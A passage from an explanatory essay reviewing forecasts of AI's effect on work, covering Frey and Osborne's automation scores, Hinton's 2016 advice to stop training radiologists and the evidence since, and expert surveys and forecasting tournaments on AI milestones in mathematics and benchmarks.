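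Next they picked nine O*NET ratings to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.

They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. For each occupation it combines the nine ratings into a number f, and a standard formula turns f into a probability:

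P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives 50%, an f of 2 gives 88%, and an f of −3 gives 5%. Their classifier, a Gaussian process, can capture curved relationships and combinations of ratings that a weighted sum would miss. They applied it to all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, so that its scores could override labels that did not fit the general pattern. Some of the changes were odd. Surveyors got 0.38 although the researchers had labelled them automatable, while hunters and trappers, labelled not automatable, got 0.77, the same as dishwashers.

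Finally, they classed any occupation scoring above 0.7 as high risk and added up the jobs. This put 47% of US employment at high risk, 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

| Occupation | Probability of computerisation |
|---|---|
| Art directors | 0.023 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |
| Software developers, applications | 0.042 |
| Mathematicians | 0.047 |
| Reporters and correspondents | 0.11 |
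| Interpreters and translators | 0.38 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |

The scores are less exact than they look. To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the hand labels and had it predict the other half. They repeated this a hundred times with different halves. On average, the classifier ranked an occupation labelled 1 above one labelled 0 in about 89% of pairs. That is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' opinions. If they were wrong to think that creative work would be hard to automate, the classifier would reproduce that mistake across 702 occupations.

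The clearest case is software, where application developers scored 0.042 and computer programmers 0.48, though the two occupations overlap heavily. In the same paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that much of software engineers' work might soon be computerisable. They expected that large databases of code would eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a human's specification, which is a fair description of what language models now do. People quoted the scores, although this written forecast was better.

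### Did the jobs disappear?

Frey and Osborne's 47% was the share of jobs that technology could take over in "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs automation would actually eliminate. The figure still became famous as a prediction of job losses.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, compared the scores with employment data, still reading them as a job-loss forecast. ITIF's *Oops* reports that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Employment of insurance underwriters, which it lists as the occupation most at risk, had grown by 16.4% by the end of 2021, while employment of recreational therapists, the safest, had shrunk by 8.9%. Across all occupations, higher scores went with slightly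 worse employment growth. The correlation was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the differences in growth (0.26 squared is 0.07).

This is evidence against plans that assumed rapid job losses. It is much weaker evidence about whether Frey and Osborne were right about what machines would be able to do, because employment also depends on demand, pay and law. For example, heavy truck drivers scored 0.79, and a company called Aurora began running trucks without drivers in Texas in 2025. Yet the United States had roughly 2 million heavy truck drivers by then, up from about 1.6 million in 2013.

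ITIF also named fashion models, school bus drivers and barbers as occupations with little chance of automation. Within a year, however, image generators were producing pictures of people who do not exist, and clothing companies had started to use those pictures.

Another criticism was that the Oxford study scored whole occupations, although people with the same job title often do different things. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, working for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead used surveys of what individual workers do, and put only 9% of US jobs at high risk. The gap between 9% and the Oxford study's 47% comes mostly from how each team treated the differences among jobs within an occupation, which suggests that neither figure could support much on its own.

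### The 2023 reappraisal

Ten years on, GPT-4 could write essays and code, and image generators could do some of designers' work. In 2023, Frey and Osborne asked in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* whether they had underestimated automation. They had rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low risk. They now thought AI could replace people in many tasks done remotely, and they expected call-centre operators and travel agents to vanish.

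They still kept the three bottlenecks, but in narrower form. Social intelligence mattered where people meet in person and build trust, and creativity mattered for real novelty. They wrote that a language model could produce another Batman plot but would not have come up with Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, the urinal he presented as a work of art. Physical work in disorderly surroundings, where mistakes can be fatal, remained hard to automate, as the roboticist Hans Moravec had observed in 1988.

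They also suggested that language models might be close to their upper limit. Developers had already used much of the available text, and the web was filling up with poor machine-written material. Training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so companies might not pay for much larger models before they had a proven business. Models trained on vast amounts of ordinary writing would tend towards average human performance. Frey and Osborne expected the bottlenecks to hold "for the foreseeable future" unless there were major breakthroughs.

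Investors paid for much larger training runs, and from 2024 developers also trained models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones, so it can learn solutions that no human has written down. This is closer to AlphaGo's self-play than to imitating average writers. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, which strongly suggests that the models of 2023 were far from their limit.

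The new training method may have been one of the breakthroughs that Frey and Osborne excluded from their forecast. But they did not say what would count as a breakthrough, which makes the forecast almost impossible to score. They came close to predicting where progress would be fastest when they wrote that AI does best where we know what we want to optimise. The models improved fastest on problems whose answers can be checked.

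In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected transport workers to be among the first replaced by computers. By 2023, after years of missed timetables, they expected self-driving vehicles to remain mostly in structured places such as ports, mines and warehouses, although they mentioned the robotaxi trials in San Francisco. Waymo had already begun expanding in ordinary city traffic before the article came out.

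### What newer exposure scores measure

Researchers have since built new exposure scores around language models, and these nearly reverse the old ranking. For the best known, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model could halve the time each O*NET task takes (Schaal, 2025, *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*). They found that about 80% of US workers had at least some exposed tasks, and that 19% had at least half of their tasks exposed.

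The 80% is not directly comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47%, because saving half the time on a task is a much lower bar than doing a whole occupation without people. The ranking of occupations is more informative. Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks on features such as how much training data exists and how much tacit knowledge the work requires. Management, science and engineering ranked as most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction as least. His index correlates strongly with Eloundou's (0.72) and negatively with Frey and Osborne's scores. Some of the agreement with Eloundou's index may come from the method, since both use language models to judge the same list of tasks. One of Schaal's three models rated almost every job with "technician" in its title as highly exposed.

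Other methods give similar results, however. Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared exposure measures from several studies and found that they converge in rating high-wage jobs as exposed. They also warn that such scores measure whether automation is feasible, not the economic, legal and social conditions that affect whether and how fast it happens.

*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) shows how large that gap is. It distinguishes what AI could do, what available tools make possible, what people use AI for, and what they hand over to it. Eloundou's measure puts about half of the work in the typical occupation within reach of a language model and suitable software. A measure based on conversations with Anthropic's Claude has a median of zero, which means at least half of all occupations had little or no recorded use, although some had a great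 deal. This second measure covers only one company's product, so people in the occupations with no recorded use may well be using another.

To measure delegation, the researchers collected about 888,000 files of instructions for AI agents that people had written and published on the software site GitHub. They compared the wording of each file with O*NET's task descriptions and scored every occupation for similarity. Computer programmers came first, management analysts third and software developers fourth. Bartenders and shampooers were near the bottom, though Frey and Osborne had estimated their probabilities of automation at 0.77 and 0.79, compared with 0.13 for management analysts.

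The occupations that scored high in 2013 and those that score high on delegation overlap by 0.33 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of occupations in both groups by the number in either. Lee and colleagues call this overlap weak. Two halves of the list picked at random would also score about 0.33, because they would share about a quarter of the occupations and together cover about three quarters. The 2013 scores therefore predict where people now delegate work to AI about as well as chance does.

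The delegation index is skewed towards programmers and people in similar work, because they publish most of the files on GitHub. A file also shows only that someone wanted an agent to do a task, not whether the agent did it well. Still, among occupations that usually require a master's degree or more, delegation falls as pay rises, even after the researchers allow for what current tools can do. The higher-paid work may be harder to specify in advance, or the professionals who do it may be freer to decide for themselves how fast to hand it over.

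All of these scores share a weakness that Frey and Osborne pointed out in 2023. They add up the tasks that a machine can do, so they miss cases where someone redesigns the work. Lamplighters lost their jobs even though no machine learned to carry a ladder through the streets and light gas lamps. Electric lamps made the ladder unnecessary, and central switches then made the lamplighter unnecessary.

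### Who relied on the rule

The routine-task rule had spread well beyond academic economics by the time Susskind criticised it. Susskind's examples of bodies that used it to think about the future of work include the World Bank, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the White House in 2016, and the International Monetary Fund in 2017. The World Bank also applied Frey and Osborne's scores and reported that two thirds of jobs in developing countries could technically be automated, though it expected low wages and slow adoption to delay the effect.

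The routine-task rule implied that education should move people out of routine work and into analysis, writing, management and other work that seemed to depend on judgement. Susskind objected that much less of this work might be safe from automation than economists supposed. The occupations the rule favoured now have the highest exposure scores, according to a 2025 review whose authors include three ILO economists. A student who followed the rule in 2016 may still have done well, since high exposure can raise pay as well as threaten it.

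## Radiology: the 2016 advice to stop training radiologists

Under the routine-task rule, computers would help people with medical diagnosis rather than replace them. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took the opposite view of radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. He thought it "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists. Hinton had helped to develop deep learning and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

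### What Hinton predicted

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about a task from his advice about an occupation. Hinton was qualified to predict how well software would read scans, but whether hospitals should stop training radiologists depended on many things outside his expertise. Two other leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, were on stage, and neither objected.

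Later accounts often leave out Hinton's qualification that "it might be ten years", which is in the wording that Data Skeptic quotes from the conference. He repeated it to Mukherjee (2017) for the New Yorker article *AI versus MD*. The forecast's deadline was therefore late 2021 or, on the looser reading, late 2026.

Hinton has since revised the date and content of his prediction. In 2023 he allowed another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In an interview published as Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had meant only that AI would interpret most medical images, "with radiologists just checking up on them". He thought he had been wrong "by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical profession was. Tripling his original five years gives 2031, though he declined to be held to that.

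He was more critical of himself in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), where he called his prediction a bad one. He had not considered that cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

The claim that AI will be "better than radiologists" is about capability, and the claim that "AI interprets most images and a doctor checks" is about adoption. Either could come true without the number of radiologists falling.

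### The evidence in 2016

Daniel Susskind, the critic of the routine-task rule, made a similar prediction to Hinton's that year. He co-wrote an article arguing that technology would replace many doctors, because much professional work is routine once broken into parts. Neural networks had overtaken older methods of classifying photographs in 2012, and scans were already digital. In 2017 Stanford researchers released CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

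But hospitals had already tried a similar technology, and the results were public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays) in 1998, after trials in which doctors with the software did better than doctors without it. By 2010, American clinics used it on about 74% of mammograms. Researchers had by then analysed 430,000 mammograms taken at 43 clinics between 1998 and 2002. At the seven clinics that had adopted the software, doctors performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer.

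One reason may be that doctors trusted the software too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a separate group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. Forecasters in 2016 could have known that good trial results might not hold in clinics, although deep learning was much better than the technology that had failed.

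### How well AI reads scans now

The most demanding public radiology test for general-purpose models is Radiology's Last Exam, a set of difficult cases from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. When it appeared in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, trainees 45% and the best model about 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported that Google's new model diagnosed 51% correctly.

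The 2026 version has 200 cases and also requires a confidence rating. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was nearly as accurate as the radiologists. The models' main remaining weakness was failing to recognise when they might be wrong. Developers have since released stronger models.

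Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, found another weakness when they gave seven leading systems 32 real patient cases. The systems tended to stop examining an image after finding one abnormality. The researchers had picked cases with features known to mislead software, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

The best hospital evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

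*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in a breast-screening trial, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. The extra cancers could have been harmless, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which was enough to establish that AI was no worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and gave no more false alarms. The trial did not measure deaths.

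If every mammogram normally gets two readings, a 44% cut in readings means about 88% got only one. AI had therefore replaced most of the second readings, a large part of a screening radiologist's work, but a radiologist still read every mammogram.

Results outside screening are promising but harder to interpret. *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, a November 2026 announcement by Mosaic Clinical Technologies, describes running the company's models on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already read. Expert panels confirmed that the models added about 40% more findings on average across 50 conditions. The models' draft reports had serious errors about as often as the original reports, or less often. The 40% figure doesn't account for findings the models missed, so it is better evidence for a doctor working with AI than for AI alone.

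In another project, software checked 494,688 chest X-rays from 41 hospitals in Hungary, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania. Radiologists reviewed the ones it flagged and sent 4,288 cases for further investigation, which confirmed 209 previously undiagnosed lung cancers. Origo's *Rejtett tüdődaganatokat talált a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) points out that there was no control group, so nobody knows how many of these cancers doctors would have found without the software.

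### What happened to radiologists

American hospitals kept training radiologists. Works in Progress reports that they offered a record 1,208 training posts in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, gives an average of $571,000 for 2025.

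The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a research body linked to the American College of Radiology, counted about 37,500 radiologists treating Medicare patients in 2023. It projected that the number would rise to about 47,100 by 2055 even if the number of training posts stays the same. This is also a forecast, and it covers a much longer period than Hinton's.

In Britain the shortage is worse. The Royal College of Radiologists reported a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in its 2024 census and expected it to reach 39% by 2029. Pay is a poor guide to the shortage there, because NHS consultants in England are on one national scale whatever their specialty, with basic pay of about £110,000 to £145,000 in 2025–26.

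Some places are also short of the technicians who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600, according to *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026). Reading scans faster does not help patients who are still waiting for a technician to scan them.

### From the task to the job

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's work. A 2012 study of three hospitals, cited in a Works in Progress article, found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and performing procedures, among other things. A reader of the article objected that the total time included meals, and that many radiologists neither teach nor perform procedures. The share of time spent interpreting images would be far higher for someone like Hinton's former student.

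The effect on staffing can be worked out with an illustrative example. Suppose reading takes 40% of the working time per scan and AI halves it. Each scan then needs 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% less time, so the same number of scans needs 20% fewer radiologist hours. If the number of scans grows by 5% a year, the hours needed return to their old level after n years, where

0.80 × 1.05ⁿ = 1

This gives n = 4.6, so growth absorbs the whole saving in under five years. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these other invented cases show.

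| Share of time spent reading | Cut in reading time | Time saved per scan | Years for 5% growth to absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | half | 20% | 4.6 |
| 40% | all | 40% | 10.5 |
| 80% | half | 40% | 10.5 |
| 80% | all | 80% | 33 |

Radiologists who do little except read scans would lose most of their work if AI took over all of the reading. If growth were only 1% a year, the 20% saving in the first row would last for 22 years.

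American imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, or about 6% a year. Hospitals were then replacing film with digital systems, which made radiologists much more productive. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans. Economists call such demand elastic, meaning that it rises a lot when the price or waiting time falls.

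Doctors order scans for other reasons. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) describes emergency doctors who send patients for scans because they lack time for a full examination or want to reduce their legal risk. Radiologists have little control over either reason.

So far, AI has usually saved less time than the example assumes. A radiologist quoted in Rochester Beacon's *Radiology in the age of AI* (2026) estimated an efficiency gain of about 5%, which one year of 5% growth would cancel out. Mosaic reports gains of 27% on CT and 31% on X-rays, but in research using its own products. Some tools add work because someone has to check every detection to find out which are false, as the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz explains in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

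### Why good tools spread slowly

A program that does well in one hospital may do worse in another, where the scanners, patients and record-keeping differ. Works in Progress reports drops in performance of up to 20 percentage points. Developers also tend to leave blurred or ambiguous images out of their training data, which removes many of the cases where a doctor would most want help. One radiologist described a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

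Retraining on local scans can help. SimonMed (2026), an American chain of imaging centres, adapted a model with more than 150,000 of its own examinations. The share of lung nodules that the model found rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest increase in false alarms. A hospital that buys the unadapted model would not get the higher figure. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of published studies, concludes that each screening programme needs to test the software on its own patients before using it.

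Most approved programs also look for a single abnormality in a single type of scan, but this is starting to change. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray products built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The product looks for several kinds of abnormality at once.

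American rules make it much easier to sell software that assists a doctor than software that replaces one. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool performs as well as products already on the market. An autonomous tool must also detect and reject images it cannot handle. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few autonomous tools that have qualified. It is only for adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers them to a specialist if the photograph is poor.

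Liability is another obstacle. Some malpractice insurers cover only readings that a doctor has reviewed, since one software fault could harm thousands of patients. The maker of IDx-DR solved this by agreeing to pay for damage caused by the software's errors when clinics follow the instructions. Other companies could do the same once they trust their products enough, so this obstacle may not last.

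About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One. Hinton blamed the slow adoption partly on the profession's conservatism. Some of that caution was sensible, given what had happened with mammograms.

### Whether the forecast changed anyone's plans

Medical students took the threat seriously. Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian students for a study published in 2019. Only 29% expected AI to replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. Among students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice, one in six ruled it out because of anxiety about AI. In 2020 Cherry Sit and colleagues reported that 49% of 484 students at 19 British medical schools were less likely to consider radiology because of AI.

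These surveys recorded intentions, and students with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also cannot separate Hinton's influence from that of everything else students had heard. American radiology programmes have still filled nearly all of their posts in recent years.

If American hospitals had followed the advice and taken no trainees for five years, they would have trained about 6,000 fewer radiologists (roughly 1,200 a year), equivalent to 16% of the 2023 workforce. Training takes at least five years after medical school, so they could not have corrected the mistake quickly.

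### Was Hinton only early?

Hinton was right that neural networks would become very good at reading scans, and that radiology would be among the first medical specialties to use them widely. About three quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised by early 2026 were for radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026). His five-year date was wrong, but his ten-year date was much closer for the task of reading scans, since AI now matches or beats radiologists at some kinds of detection and is nearly as accurate on hard cases.

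Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few difficult ones. This is plausible because the models improved from 30% to near-human accuracy on very hard cases in about a year, and companies are now testing systems that draft the whole report. Hinton also points out that software can learn from far more scans than any doctor will see.

Gans argues that because radiologists looked like the workers most at risk, their prosperity should make people less worried about other jobs. But for most of the decade, hospitals' tools each found one kind of abnormality, and a doctor had to sign the report. Radiologists' success under those conditions is weak evidence about what will happen if software can write complete reports and regulators let it be used without a doctor.

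The advice was still wrong even if the forecast was only too early, because students and hospitals had to decide in 2016. A forecast that AI will take over "eventually" can never be proved wrong. Someone who began five years of specialist training in 2017 could have qualified in 2022 and would have nine years of well-paid practice by 2031, even if Hinton's revised date turns out to be correct.

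## Surveys and forecasting tournaments, and what they missed in mathematics

In May and June 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, and four colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They wrote to 1,634 researchers, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results.

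The questionnaire included 32 milestones, such as folding laundry as well as a shop assistant, writing a school history essay that would get a high grade, and winning the World Series of Poker. For each milestone, at least 24 randomly chosen respondents estimated when it would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to, so the forecasts were about capability rather than adoption.

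### How the 2016 forecasts scored

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones after six and a half years. The researchers' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19, which is respectable, since answering 50% to everything scores 0.25 and guessing at random scores 0.33.

Levermore tested whether the researchers had been too cautious or too bold by shortening or lengthening all their predicted waiting times and scoring the forecasts again.

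| Change to the 2016 forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times sooner or later | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Both kinds of shift made the forecasts worse, so the researchers had the general pace about right. Shuffling the dates made them even worse, which suggests that the researchers also had some idea of which tasks would come first. But they did only slightly better than a forecaster who knew that 10 of the 32 milestones would arrive but not which ones. That forecaster could have answered 31% every time and scored 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.21, compared with the researchers' 0.19.

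Some of the judgements were also debatable. Levermore thought the true number of milestones reached could be between 7 and 15, partly because laboratories may have had unpublished results. He also rounded probabilities down to the nearest figure the researchers had given, which made their forecasts look more cautious than they were.

A 2022 repeat of the survey, in which Grace's team asked a mostly different group the same questions, makes the good score look partly lucky. The blogger Scott Alexander compares both sets of answers with what happened in *Through a Glass Darkly*. On the 2016 list, AI reached about as many milestones late as early. On the 2022 list, nine milestones came sooner than the respondents' median date and none came later. The respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon.

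AI systems had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. A program called Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, yet respondents to the 2022 survey expected a machine to be good enough for the World Series of Poker in 2027. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which met five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

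Alexander argues that many respondents hadn't thought the question through and chose a waiting time that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty. Someone who always answers "about six years" for a fairly hard task will look accurate in one survey and badly wrong in the next. The evidence only partly fits this explanation. If respondents had always named the same waiting time, their predicted dates would have been six years later in the second survey, but the median shift was three years.

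### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The researchers' answers on human-level AI were even less stable. In 2016 Grace's team asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. The team asked the others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years.

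In every round of the survey, respondents have predicted that machines will be able to do all tasks before they can do all occupations. But occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In the latest round, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

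Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know why respondents gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks, but they suggest several reasons. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expected to be automated last. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further off. People may also picture physical work when they read "occupation", or think about adoption although the question tells them not to. Only the respondents who got the "tasks" question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

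Asking for a year instead of a probability also changes the forecasts a lot, though it should make no difference. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the year by which the chance of machines doing all tasks would reach 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the chance of this happening by certain fixed years, and their answers implied that the chance would reach 50% in 34 years. Grace's team averages the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

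AI Impacts ran the survey carefully. According to its *FAQ*, the team writes to every author it can find from the chosen conferences, pays respondents, and keeps the invitation vague to avoid especially attracting people with strong views. About 15% replied in 2023, which is normal for a survey of that size. The problem is that researchers who work on computer vision or robot arms may never have thought about the question before. AI Impacts advises treating the answers as rough estimates.

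*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is little help to a planner deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI within a career, but it describes the respondents' uncertainty better than either date alone.

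### The 2021 contest on school mathematics

Narrower questions are easier to check, and forecasters have asked about mathematics at every level from school contests to famous open problems. The 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. By 2022 the median answer had moved to 2027. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam papers, on which the best human scored 90. The 2016 forecast was about 25 years too late, and the 2022 forecast was less than two years too late.

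A 2021 contest produced the first big miss in mathematics. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had the forecasting company Hypermind offer prizes for predicting AI scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them, while a computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics had solved about 40%. The paper that introduced MATH had said that simply making models larger would be impractical for reaching strong mathematical reasoning.

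The forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022. They expected a score of about 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly optimistic. Google's Minerva reached 50.3% by the June 2022 deadline.

Google's researchers did this with an existing language model. They trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. Each step helped, and together they raised the score far faster than the early results had suggested. The forecasters had very little history to extrapolate from, since the benchmark was only a few months old.

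In the same contest, the forecasters overestimated progress in protecting image-recognition systems against deliberately altered pictures. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published an analysis of another AI tournament from that period, held on the forecasting site Metaculus. Participants in that tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research output.

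### Olympiad gold in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022. Its organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute mainly wanted to know whether people who disagreed about threats to humanity could persuade each other, but they also asked many short-term questions. By 2025 they could settle 38 of the 172 questions.

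One question asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The forecasts for this and three benchmarks appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

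| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% gives 0.84. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, so the specialists' better forecast would have been of little practical use. The wider gap on the benchmarks is more informative and suggests that knowing the field helped.

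Yet across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The superforecasters tended to expect less change, which made them less accurate on AI but often helped on the many questions about energy, weapons and disease. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

### Why simple rules did as well as people

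The institute also scored two mechanical forecasts, one of no change and one that continued the recent trend. The typical superforecaster or specialist beat neither, but both groups did far better than educated members of the public.

This is not very surprising, because many of the questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that move slowly. A rule that predicts no change is nearly unbeatable on such questions, and a person who finds a clever reason to predict change will almost always do worse. Some forecasters also guess too high and others too low, and either error lowers their scores, whereas a rule gives the same answer every time.

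The cost of that variation can be calculated. For a group of forecasters answering one question,

average individual score = score of the average forecast + variance of the forecasts

Suppose three people give an event a 10%, 30% and 50% chance, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.25, an average of 0.117. Their average forecast is 30%, which scores 0.09. The difference of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and averaging them removes it from the score.

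In the tournament, the median answer was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual answers. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the "no change" rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts also cannot remove a shared error. If nearly everyone thinks Olympiad gold is a decade away, the median forecast will also be about a decade.

Simple rules would not necessarily have predicted these AI results either, despite their good overall record. A forecast of "no change" would have been badly wrong for every benchmark in the table. Extrapolating a trend requires past results, and it is often unclear which ones to use when the benchmark is new.

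### FrontierMath and the 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, models were doing so well on MATH that researchers needed harder problems. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, has several hundred, ranging from undergraduate to research level. Each has an answer that software can check.

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey around the start of 2025 asking how high AI systems would score on this and four other benchmarks by the end of the year. The 421 participants came mostly through social media and the site's newsletter. Nearly three quarters had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in Grace's surveys did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the group forecast was the median of participants' median predictions.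 Epoch AI compares that forecast with the results.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
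| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

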